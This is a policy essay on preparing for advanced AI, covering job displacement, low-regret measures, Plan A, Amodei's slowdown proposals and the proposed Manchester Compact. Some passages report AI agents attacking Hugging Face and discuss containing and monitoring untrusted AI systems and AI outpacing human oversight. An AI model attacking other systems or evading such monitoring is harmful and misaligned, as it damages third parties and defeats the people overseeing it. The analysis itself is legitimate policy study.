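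EPI's and Stanford's findings can both be true. A general lack of hiring may explain most of the unemployment among young people, while AI makes it somewhat worse in the exposed occupations. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions other studies that found similar declines in hiring for exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, also from 2022. These studies make it less likely that the gap is peculiar to ADP's customers, but they have the same timing problem.

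The gap is well documented. AI is a poor explanation for why it began, but it more plausibly contributed to the gap's recent growth, since AI adoption rose while the gap widened. Nobody has yet shown how much of the gap is due to AI.

### Proving that AI cost someone a job

Designers of a programme for people displaced by AI have to decide who qualifies. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation that studies inequality, examined how this was decided for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by imports. The minority of workers who received help may have benefited more than economists used to think, but the programme's results were sharply limited because it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for.

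AI would make it harder to decide what caused a job loss. A company may adopt AI, lose a big customer and face higher interest rates in the same year, and then dismiss 50 people. Economists with millions of payroll records disagree about whether AI caused a decline in hiring, and a caseworker would have only one file. A company that never uses AI may close because a rival adopted it. Employers may also have reasons to blame AI or to deny its role. If AI leads a company to hire fewer people, those it would have hired have no dismissal to use as evidence.

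A programme that requires proof that AI caused a job loss costs less than one that pays everyone who loses a job. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI. If an office recognises 60% of the real cases and wrongly approves 10% of the others, it pays 250 people and leaves out 120 of those it was set up to help. Paying all 1,000 people the same benefit would leave out nobody but cost four times as much, before counting what the first programme spends on investigations and appeals.

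The other 700 have also lost their incomes, so the extra money isn't wasted. Unemployment insurance pays people whether they lost their jobs to a machine, a foreign competitor or a recession, much as some countries compensate injured people regardless of who was at fault. It therefore remains useful if AI displaces different people from the ones planners expected, or hardly anyone.

Congress could still make AI companies pay by taxing AI use, or the profits from it, and spending the money on everyone who loses a job. Only the tax office would then need a definition of AI, and claimants wouldn't have to prove anything about AI.

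### The case against acting early

In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist argues for repairing unemployment insurance instead of creating new programmes for AI. Her research with Molly Kinder of Brookings has found no mass disruption so far, and she doubts that anyone can predict who will need help. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them, but the profession is now more popular than ever. Subsidies for retraining radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need them. A government that now focuses its spending on workers aged 22 to 25 could make the same mistake, because the young may adapt more easily and people in mid-career may be worse affected.

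Past automation gives governments some reason to be patient. Industrial robots lowered employment in the United States between 1990 and 2007 but did not cause mass unemployment. When telephone companies automated their switchboards, later generations found other work. But the operators who lost their jobs suffered, so a government that waits for the labour market to adjust still needs to support workers harmed by the change.

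These precedents involve machines that took over particular tasks, so they are less informative about AI that could do most paid work. In that case, according to Anthropic's framework, retraining and job matching may not restore full employment. Economists' forecasts range from modest productivity growth to a doubling of output with collapsing wages. Unemployment insurance lasts about half a year in most American states, which would be far too little if wages collapsed.

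Several of the measures for "almost any scenario" also have an uneven record. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, though shorter courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Its review of job-recommendation systems found only modest effects on how many people return to work. Tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

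Most of the cost of a triggered measure arises only if unemployment rises, which answers much of the objection to acting early. Legislators can agree on the payments and the trigger now and spend almost nothing while AI's effects stay small. States do, however, have to replace their old payment software before a surge of claims arrives. That work costs money whether or not AI displaces anyone, but it would also help in an ordinary recession. Another reform on Brookings's list would have benefits replace more of the higher salaries that office workers stand to lose, and Congress would have to decide on it in advance.

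## The Institute for Progress's low-regret measures

Most preparations for AI cost money from the first day, so a government has to decide whether to pay for them before it knows how fast AI will improve. Payments that start only when unemployment rises are an exception. A government can look for low-regret measures, which are worth taking whether AI improves quickly or slowly. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed 23 such measures for automated AI R&D.

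The institute was responding to a July open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI R&D, meaning deliberately slowing or redirecting it. They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating their research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down would help.

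### What the institute proposes

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports some empirical support for the first claim. In one Anthropic experiment, AI models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. If computing power runs short or discoveries get harder, even full automation might only maintain the present trend.

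The other two claims rest on qualitative arguments, which the team could not rule out. The team still wants the government to prepare, partly for fear that politicians might panic and, for example, ban new data centres.

If pacing becomes necessary, the team would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. This is an if-then commitment with the "if" unspecified, because the report leaves the thresholds to a government agency. It gives only a few illustrative examples, such as an AI system that can break a widely used form of encryption.

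For measures to take now, the team set five criteria. Each measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI R&D proves unlikely
- avoid putting the more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies

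The 23 measures fall into seven areas.

| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A duty to report incidents involving models that a company uses only internally |
| State capacity | 3 | More money for the government's AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a sudden acceleration in capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | Research on how to check what a data centre is computing |
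| Resilience | 2 | AI-assisted repair of open-source software |
| The American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China on common guidelines |

Each of the two resilience measures is a bundle of projects. One includes larger stockpiles of respirators and $80 million a year for a system to detect new germs. Even so, it is a little odd that a report about low-regret measures has only two on resilience, where benefits are easiest to show even if AI R&D isn't automated.

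### Three measures against the criteria

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the American government. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and earlier recommended that it have a staff of 184. The Institute also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official and to place some of its staff inside AI companies.

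This measure has few downsides. If AI progress stalled, the government would still need people to test what existing models can do in cybersecurity and biology. Hiring more testers wouldn't slow the spread of AI unless the government made companies wait for the results. Cautious companies would lose nothing, and they might gain, because CAISI could help pay for their safety teams' computing.

The last criterion is harder to meet. CAISI would place staff inside the companies, award them contracts and advise on which products they may export. A company that got on well with its resident officials could gain an advantage over a smaller rival that had none. Unless Congress made access compulsory, CAISI would also need the companies' permission to place staff there, so this part of the plan depends on developers' conduct.

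A second proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to develop verification technology. Countries that agree to limit dangerous AI research will want to know whether the others are complying, ideally without seeing one another's secrets. One method is to meter a data centre's power use, because training a model usually produces higher and more synchronised peaks than running it. An operator might be able to disguise these peaks, at some cost.

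Another method is to re-run a random sample of a data centre's jobs and compare the results with what the operator declared. If the operator has hidden 300 forbidden jobs and inspectors re-run 1% of all jobs, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). Spot checks don't cover undeclared data centres, so the institute also wants intelligence agencies to look for them.

Verification meets the fourth criterion better than almost anything else in the report, because it lets a careful company or country accept limits without having to trust its rivals. It should also reduce the burden on harmless uses of AI, because without it governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut data centres down.

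The side benefits of verification are less certain. Companies might use the technology to prove that they have not trained a model on dangerous virology data, but that would hardly justify the programme if AI R&D were never automated. The main argument for verification is its low cost. A good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. There is also some risk of misuse, because a government could surveil its own companies with tools that reveal what a data centre computes.

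The chip controls are the most doubtful of the three. According to the institute, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its models are about eight months ahead. Chinese companies still buy some powerful American chips, smuggle others and rent more through cloud services abroad. Cutting off this access and restricting chip-making machines could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold and lengthen the lead in models by several months.

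The controls slow the spread of AI in China generally, not just dangerous research, because Chinese hospitals need chips too. The institute answers that chips are scarce, so each one China doesn't get is available to an American user. The controls also apply however cautious China is, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion and the proposed talks. The institute regards the lead as leverage in those talks, but China may see the controls as a reason not to trust the other side.

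The lead also wouldn't last on its own. The institute estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance may fall at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power would catch up within about a year, and one with a hundredth within about two. American companies could use the extra time to work on safety, but the controls don't require it, and the companies could instead use the time to automate their research sooner. The controls are low-regret for someone who wants the United States to stay ahead for other reasons, but other people have less reason to consider them so.

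### Choosing between a small and a large measure

Suppose the government can take a small measure, a large one, or neither. The small one costs 1 and is worth 10 if AI keeps improving, but only 0.5 if progress stalls. The large one costs 8 and is worth 20 if AI keeps improving, but nothing if progress stalls. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that actually happens.

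| | Net value if growth continues | Net value if it stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small measure | 9 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Large measure | 12 | −8 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The most a government can regret the small measure is 3, if growth continues and the large measure would have brought 12 instead of 9. It can regret the large measure by as much as 8, which is what doing nothing would have saved if growth stalls. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as low as possible therefore takes the small measure, and it doesn't have to estimate how likely growth is to continue.

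A government that assigns a probability, *p*, to continued growth can compare the measures' expected values. The small measure has an expected value of 9*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 9.5*p* − 0.5. The large one has an expected value of 12*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 8. The large measure is better only if 10.5*p* is more than 7.5, so *p* must be above about 71%.

The small measure is better than doing nothing whenever *p* exceeds about 5%, so a minister who thinks continued growth has a 10% chance and one who thinks it has a 70% chance can both vote for it. This is the main attraction of low-regret measures in a field where experts disagree this much, and planners use the same reasoning in decision making under deep uncertainty.

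The result depends on the numbers. If the large measure were worth more than 25 when growth continues, the small one would have the higher maximum regret.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy from a different view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed the world, but people and institutions took decades to make use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

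The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes several steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations then change how they work. In slides named after the essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies built them into code editors, which some people now use to make simple apps of their own. Each step has its own speed limit. Suppose discovering a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. If AI cut discovery to a week, patients would still wait about seven years.

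A planner who accepts this doesn't have to predict the next model. Capabilities can double every four months while a hospital changes its procedures once in five years, and the hospital's pace largely determines when patients notice a difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI's dangers are too unreliable to justify drastic restrictions, which would make things worse if the forecasts were wrong. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and to rely on resilience against catastrophes, because it helps under many forecasts.

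Criminals are a problem for this view because they can adopt a new tool without an organization's approval, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026. While they rely on slow diffusion in their argument about jobs, their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on what society does to help the defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought that dangers that surprise even its developers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

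Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They want stronger reasons for such measures, but don't rule them out. Early testing of models ranks low on this scale, and they think it could give defenders useful time. They also consider export controls on chips modest, but think these do far less to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. This is another reason to count on the institute's chip controls for a few months at most.

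The Institute for Progress admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and partly blames the American federal government's slowness to act. It is also easier to justify a rule for a few AI companies than a change across society. But slow institutions are a problem for the Institute's own policy too. Although they delay harm from AI that organisations have to adopt, they also delay defences against people who adopt it right away.

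### Their replies to the results of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on slow AI progress, and they have made this clearer as models improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They announced a research organisation, STABL, that will study what slows AI's effects and how institutions should change. For example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

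They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but say that most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this August evidence as early and based on two case studies. It came out before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. But METR found something similar in November, when models designed evaluations that its staff could not use.

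The year's biggest results fit the distinction too. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was first 17.4 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Almost no work in a ministry or hospital has such a check.

The Anthropic experiment that the institute cites is a mixed case. The models had a measurable score to improve, but the problem was open-ended and they had to propose and test their own hypotheses. They still did far better than the two humans. If reviewers start to accept agents' papers on questions without such a score, Kapoor and colleagues will have lost their best evidence that AI research is still hard to automate. They plan to repeat the tests regularly. Even without that evidence, their argument about hospitals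 and courts could still hold, because faster invention doesn't make courts hear cases more often.

### A common aim for people who disagree

In March, RAND (2026) proposed in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that governments make resilience the central goal of AI policy, because experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, whether fast progress is desirable, how dangerous it is to adopt AI, and what governments should do. RAND applies this goal to the economy, to individuals and communities, and to national security. It contrasts resilience with the do-nothing approach to social media and the wait-and-see approach to AI, neither of which made society stronger.

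People can want a hospital to survive a cyberattack whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or never, but they may still disagree about how much to spend on it. Someone who expects a crisis within two years would replace the hospital's old computers now, while someone who expects slow change would wait until they wear out. RAND's proposal gives both a reason to discuss the problem together, but it doesn't settle the budget.

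A later RAND paper goes further. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows which path to superintelligence is best. The strategy includes verification technology, expertise in regulation and emergency plans, much like the institute's list. The Thames planners likewise reserved land to keep their options open.

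### What happens to plans if progress stalls

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a stall in AI progress could be dangerous, even though it would give everyone more time. Progress might stall because investors lose patience with AI companies or because current methods stop improving. Politicians would then remember the warnings about imminent catastrophe and conclude that the people who gave them were wrong. They would trust those people less next time, and the industry would press politicians to remove safety rules to restart progress.

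During a stall, the resources for the next jump would keep accumulating. Chips get cheaper for reasons that have little to do with AI, and more people learn to work with AI. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys eight times as much computing after a six-year stall. A company that then found a better method could use all of these resources at once, and society would see several years' worth of progress in a much shorter time.

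Leicht adds that people would adopt the new systems faster. When ChatGPT appeared, hardly anyone depended on language models, so their early faults did little damage. After a stall, companies and public services would already have AI built into their work, and a new system with new faults could reach all of them quickly. Safety methods designed for the old systems might not work on the new one.

No such stall came in the two years after Leicht wrote. The accumulation is also less certain than he suggests, because so much of the recent spending on chips and power stations is for AI that a collapse in AI investment would probably slow both. The argument about trust is stronger, because it requires only that a few confident predictions fail.

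He recommends that people who warn about AI say from the start that progress could plateau, and that governments build expertise instead of relying on one forecast. The extra staff at CAISI would be a good example of that expertise, but they would be an obvious target for cuts in the third year of a stall, so Congress would do well to fund them for longer than that.

### Whether low-regret measures are enough

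A measure that is acceptable in every scenario may be too weak in the worst one. The example above could include a third possibility, in which automated research makes AI improve so fast that the large measure is worth 100 and the small one still only 10. The small measure's largest regret would then rise from 3 to 83, while the large one's would stay at 8. Even a small chance of this third possibility can also change which measure has the higher expected value. If the chance of a stall is 45%, the large measure becomes the better choice once the third possibility has a probability of just over 2%.

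Whether a measure counts as low-regret depends on which futures the government considers. But the institute's third criterion excludes measures that are expensive and useful only in the worst case, and the worst case may require those measures.

Some people close to the technology consider that case realistic. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, because none has learned to control and monitor its models well enough. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the July letter, argues that society can't adapt unless progress slows. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

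The institute's team answers this objection only indirectly. It calls the $84 million for CAISI a minimum and says that managing a response to automated AI R&D would probably take much more. It also expects better defences to let society tolerate more AI progress before having to slow it down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but that their preferred form of it will be impossible without preparation now. On this view, the 23 measures prepare for stronger ones. Clark (2026) made a similar point in *Import AI 468*, writing that the measures would give countries more options. He co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the companies affected.

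This is a good reply if there is time to finish the groundwork. The report notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by about 2028, while a new power line in the United States takes about ten years to plan and build. Verification technology has few working prototypes. The measures have no completion dates, and they set no level of AI progress at which the government would move from preparing to acting.

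If the worst case came in 2027, the US government could still restrict American companies by law, since domestic enforcement needs no new technology. But it would have no reliable way to check whether China was doing the same, and would have to choose between a crude restriction and none. People who think the worst case is likely want governments to agree on a binding slowdown before then, even though that would be a serious mistake if progress stalled anyway.

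## AI 2040 and other proposals to slow development

A society can build only so many defences at once. Suppose it can work on three at a time and each takes two years, so it finishes an average of 1.5 a year. It can keep up if AI creates one new danger a year that needs its own defence, but if AI creates three, the backlog grows by 1.5 a year. More money helps for a while, but many of the defences need the same engineers and officials. Once new dangers arrive fast enough, the backlog will keep growing unless they slow down.

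Backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but nobody has a comparable remedy for AI systems that are more capable than people and no longer obey them. People who expect such systems to arrive soon want to slow AI development as well as prepare for its effects. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), Mowshowitz traces much of the disagreement about pacing to different expectations of how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes.

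### How Plan A works

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a slowdown. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the team would like to happen instead, which it calls Plan A. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, although the team does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. It is written as a year-by-year story because the team thinks most AI policy proposals stop seeming plausible when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

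The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. By the late 2020s, alarming events have convinced the American government that it can't control AI while the race continues, and that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone. In 2029 it proposes a joint agreement, and China accepts. The team considers this plausible because Chinese leaders would have similar fears and would gain from an enforced tie, since China is behind.

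Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories. They then trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres, which are hard to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a power station produces. The team estimates that they would find 98.5% of the chips. The chips they find go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries can check what the chips are computing.

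The countries also make all AI research public, so governments can see what the companies are doing and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. The team wants this because even an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could let a handful of people take over the world if nobody else had a similar one.

Another safeguard, which the team calls "mutually assured compute destruction", lets each side threaten the other's computing hardware. Suppose that successful cheating is worth *G* to a country, that its hardware is worth *C*, and that the other side detects cheating with probability *p* and always retaliates by destroying the hardware. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*G* is more than *pC*. If success is worth ten times as much as the hardware, the threat deters cheating only if detection is more than 91% likely. The first country with superintelligence might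 gain almost everything, so the threat is of little use without very good inspections.

In the early 2030s, companies resume training stronger models. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the governments almost stop raising the ceiling around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at nearly all tasks.

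AI 2040 doesn't assume these systems can be trusted. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Under these conditions, huge numbers of AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the result, they give AI control over things such as nuclear weapons, so that nobody can start a war or stage a coup. Human leaders still make everyday policy. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards, about ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

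### What could break the agreement

*Plan A by AI 2040* assumes that AI companies will build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that no company will slow down much on its own. It also assumes that people can safely contain AI as capable as the best human experts, and that such AI can do useful research on alignment. The plan describes some of these assumptions as mildly controversial but likely to turn out fairly reasonable. If such AI can't do useful alignment research, the world would reach 2040 with far more capable AI and no way to make it safe.

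The political assumptions seem weaker. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American leaders would have to accept by about 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way. The commenter also doubted that a government that believed this would leave AI companies in private hands.

Alexander explains the plan has a deadline because the agreement could collapse if it lasted too long. The START and New START treaties limited nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once an ordinary university computer can train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might train one. A country could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to develop military AI in secret. The team calculates that a secret program of this size would take more than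 a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

That last estimate seems to depend on algorithms improving slowly. If the computing power needed for a given performance fell to a third each year, 1.5% of a country's chips could match the starting performance of all of them in just under four years. If it fell to a tenth each year, as the Institute for Progress thinks it may, this would take less than two years. A secret project could also use everything that other researchers published. The governments would therefore have to hold back research on better algorithms, which is harder to inspect than a data centre.

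### Amodei's essays and the employees' letter

During 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became more willing to slow AI development. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) warned that even the latest government action was at least a year behind the technology. He wanted governments to require AI models to pass safety tests, as aircraft must, and to block or withdraw models that fail. This would delay unsafe models but not limit how fast companies could improve their models.

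Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no product, which the American state laws can miss. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capability.

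The employees' open letter followed in July. Its signatories wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked for the ability to slow AI down later and took no position on whether to do it now (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi), so people who disagree about a slowdown could both sign.

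In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued this because progress had sped up since about the summer, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could spread across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By comparison, Plan A would delay superintelligence for about a decade.

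Amodei proposed that companies first admit independent evaluators with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would later negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the one step Anthropic promised to take alone lets others check its work but doesn't slow it down.

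Companies that agree to limit their speed also risk breaking competition law. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Amodei wants the American government to grant an antitrust exemption so that rivals can discuss slowing down. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised companies on how to reduce the legal risk.

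On 30 November, Amodei published a second part with five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them as risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a legal waiting period, and the power to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. During the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a new model to develop its successor.

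Suppose a company takes six months to build each model, and all work on the next one has to wait 90 days. Each model then takes nine months, which slows the company by a third. If automated research cuts the building time to one month, each model takes four months with the wait, and the company builds three a year instead of twelve. However fast automated research becomes, a 90-day wait allows about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait therefore slows development more as research speeds up. But it limits only the number of generations, and each could be a larger advance than the last.

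Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers these waiting periods too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He says the proposal would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make a dangerous model look safe. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would restrict the government's power to block models. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on the proposal one of his top priorities, so it will be fairly easy to see whether Anthropic supports a strong bill.

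### The AI Security Institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

The British government received a similar warning from its own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. They warned that, if nothing changes, AI may improve too quickly for people to keep overseeing and controlling it, but they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

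The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes more of the letter. According to the letter, AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the techniques will fail, but AISI's warning deserves more weight than a company's because AISI has tested many of the strongest models itself and, unlike Anthropic, has no product to sell.

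Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. None of these aims limits the speed of development, though a requirement to keep AI under control could slow companies down if governments enforced it.

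The summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, and AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami.

### What the new Congress could do

A compact to slow AI down would need the United States to join, but President Donald Trump opposes the idea. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

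Congress may be more willing. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November elections. He also cites polls in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say too slowly. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required in the Senate. But overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

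Wiblin suggests ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could start with measures popular in both parties, such as better protection against model theft and mandatory incident reports. It could attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget. The American counterpart of AISI would be an obvious candidate for more funding, since it gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. The Senate could also reject nominees for AI posts, and both chambers could question company staff under oath.

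He doubts this will be enough. He wants AI companies to slow down while their models are around human level, to have time to check what they have built. He thinks getting the votes for this will take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack, so he advises people to draft good legislation now. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year of the agreement in Plan A, so the next president may matter more to that plan than the new Congress.

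The proposals differ a good deal in what they would limit.

| Proposal | Limit on AI development | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A shared capability ceiling, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | The United States and China |
| Employees' letter | None yet, only tools for a later slowdown | The American government and foreign partners |
| Amodei's second essay | A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their successors, and safeguards above set thresholds | Congress and the president |
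| Manchester Compact | No explicit limit | G20 governments |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI until federal rules exist | Congress and the president |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September. Some people who know Plan A well support a complete shutdown. One participant in the online discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls handing control to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent". The main counterargument is that a ban on all progress would eventually collapse too, and the world would have to make the same choice again.

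### Objections to a slowdown

Governments can't yet verify an agreement like Plan A. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. That would be soon enough for an agreement in 2029 if development starts promptly, but too late for one in 2027. Until then, governments could count chips and inspect factories. This takes no new technology, but it shows only where the chips are, not what they compute.

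A slowdown can also leave companies with a large amount of computing power, which they could use for a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the agreement fails, much as Leicht feared after a stall. Plan A would make this problem worse. It would give citizens a yearly payment pegged to computing power, and the payment rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This suggests that the team expects computing power to grow about 64-fold in two years. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could quickly move much of that computing power into research on stronger models. The countries could reduce the risk by limiting the number of chips instead of what companies do with them. This would be easier to verify, but people would get fewer of the benefits that the plan promises.

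Opponents also suspect that the leading companies would gain from rules they helped write. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. It adds that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that the feared harm didn't come. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but the attack on Hugging Face did happen.

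The suspicion applies more to Amodei's proposals than to Plan A. Amodei would let the leading developers keep their lead and discuss with each other how fast to go, although his thresholds would spare small developers. Under Plan A, the leading developers would have to publish their research and let others catch up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, raised a similar objection, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Chinese leaders have some reason to believe this, since Amodei does want tighter controls on chips for China alongside any slowdown.

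For many people, the main drawback of slowing AI development is the delay to new medicines and other benefits. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. A one-year delay would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than 1.25 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a delay would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because the whole risk is smaller than either reduction.

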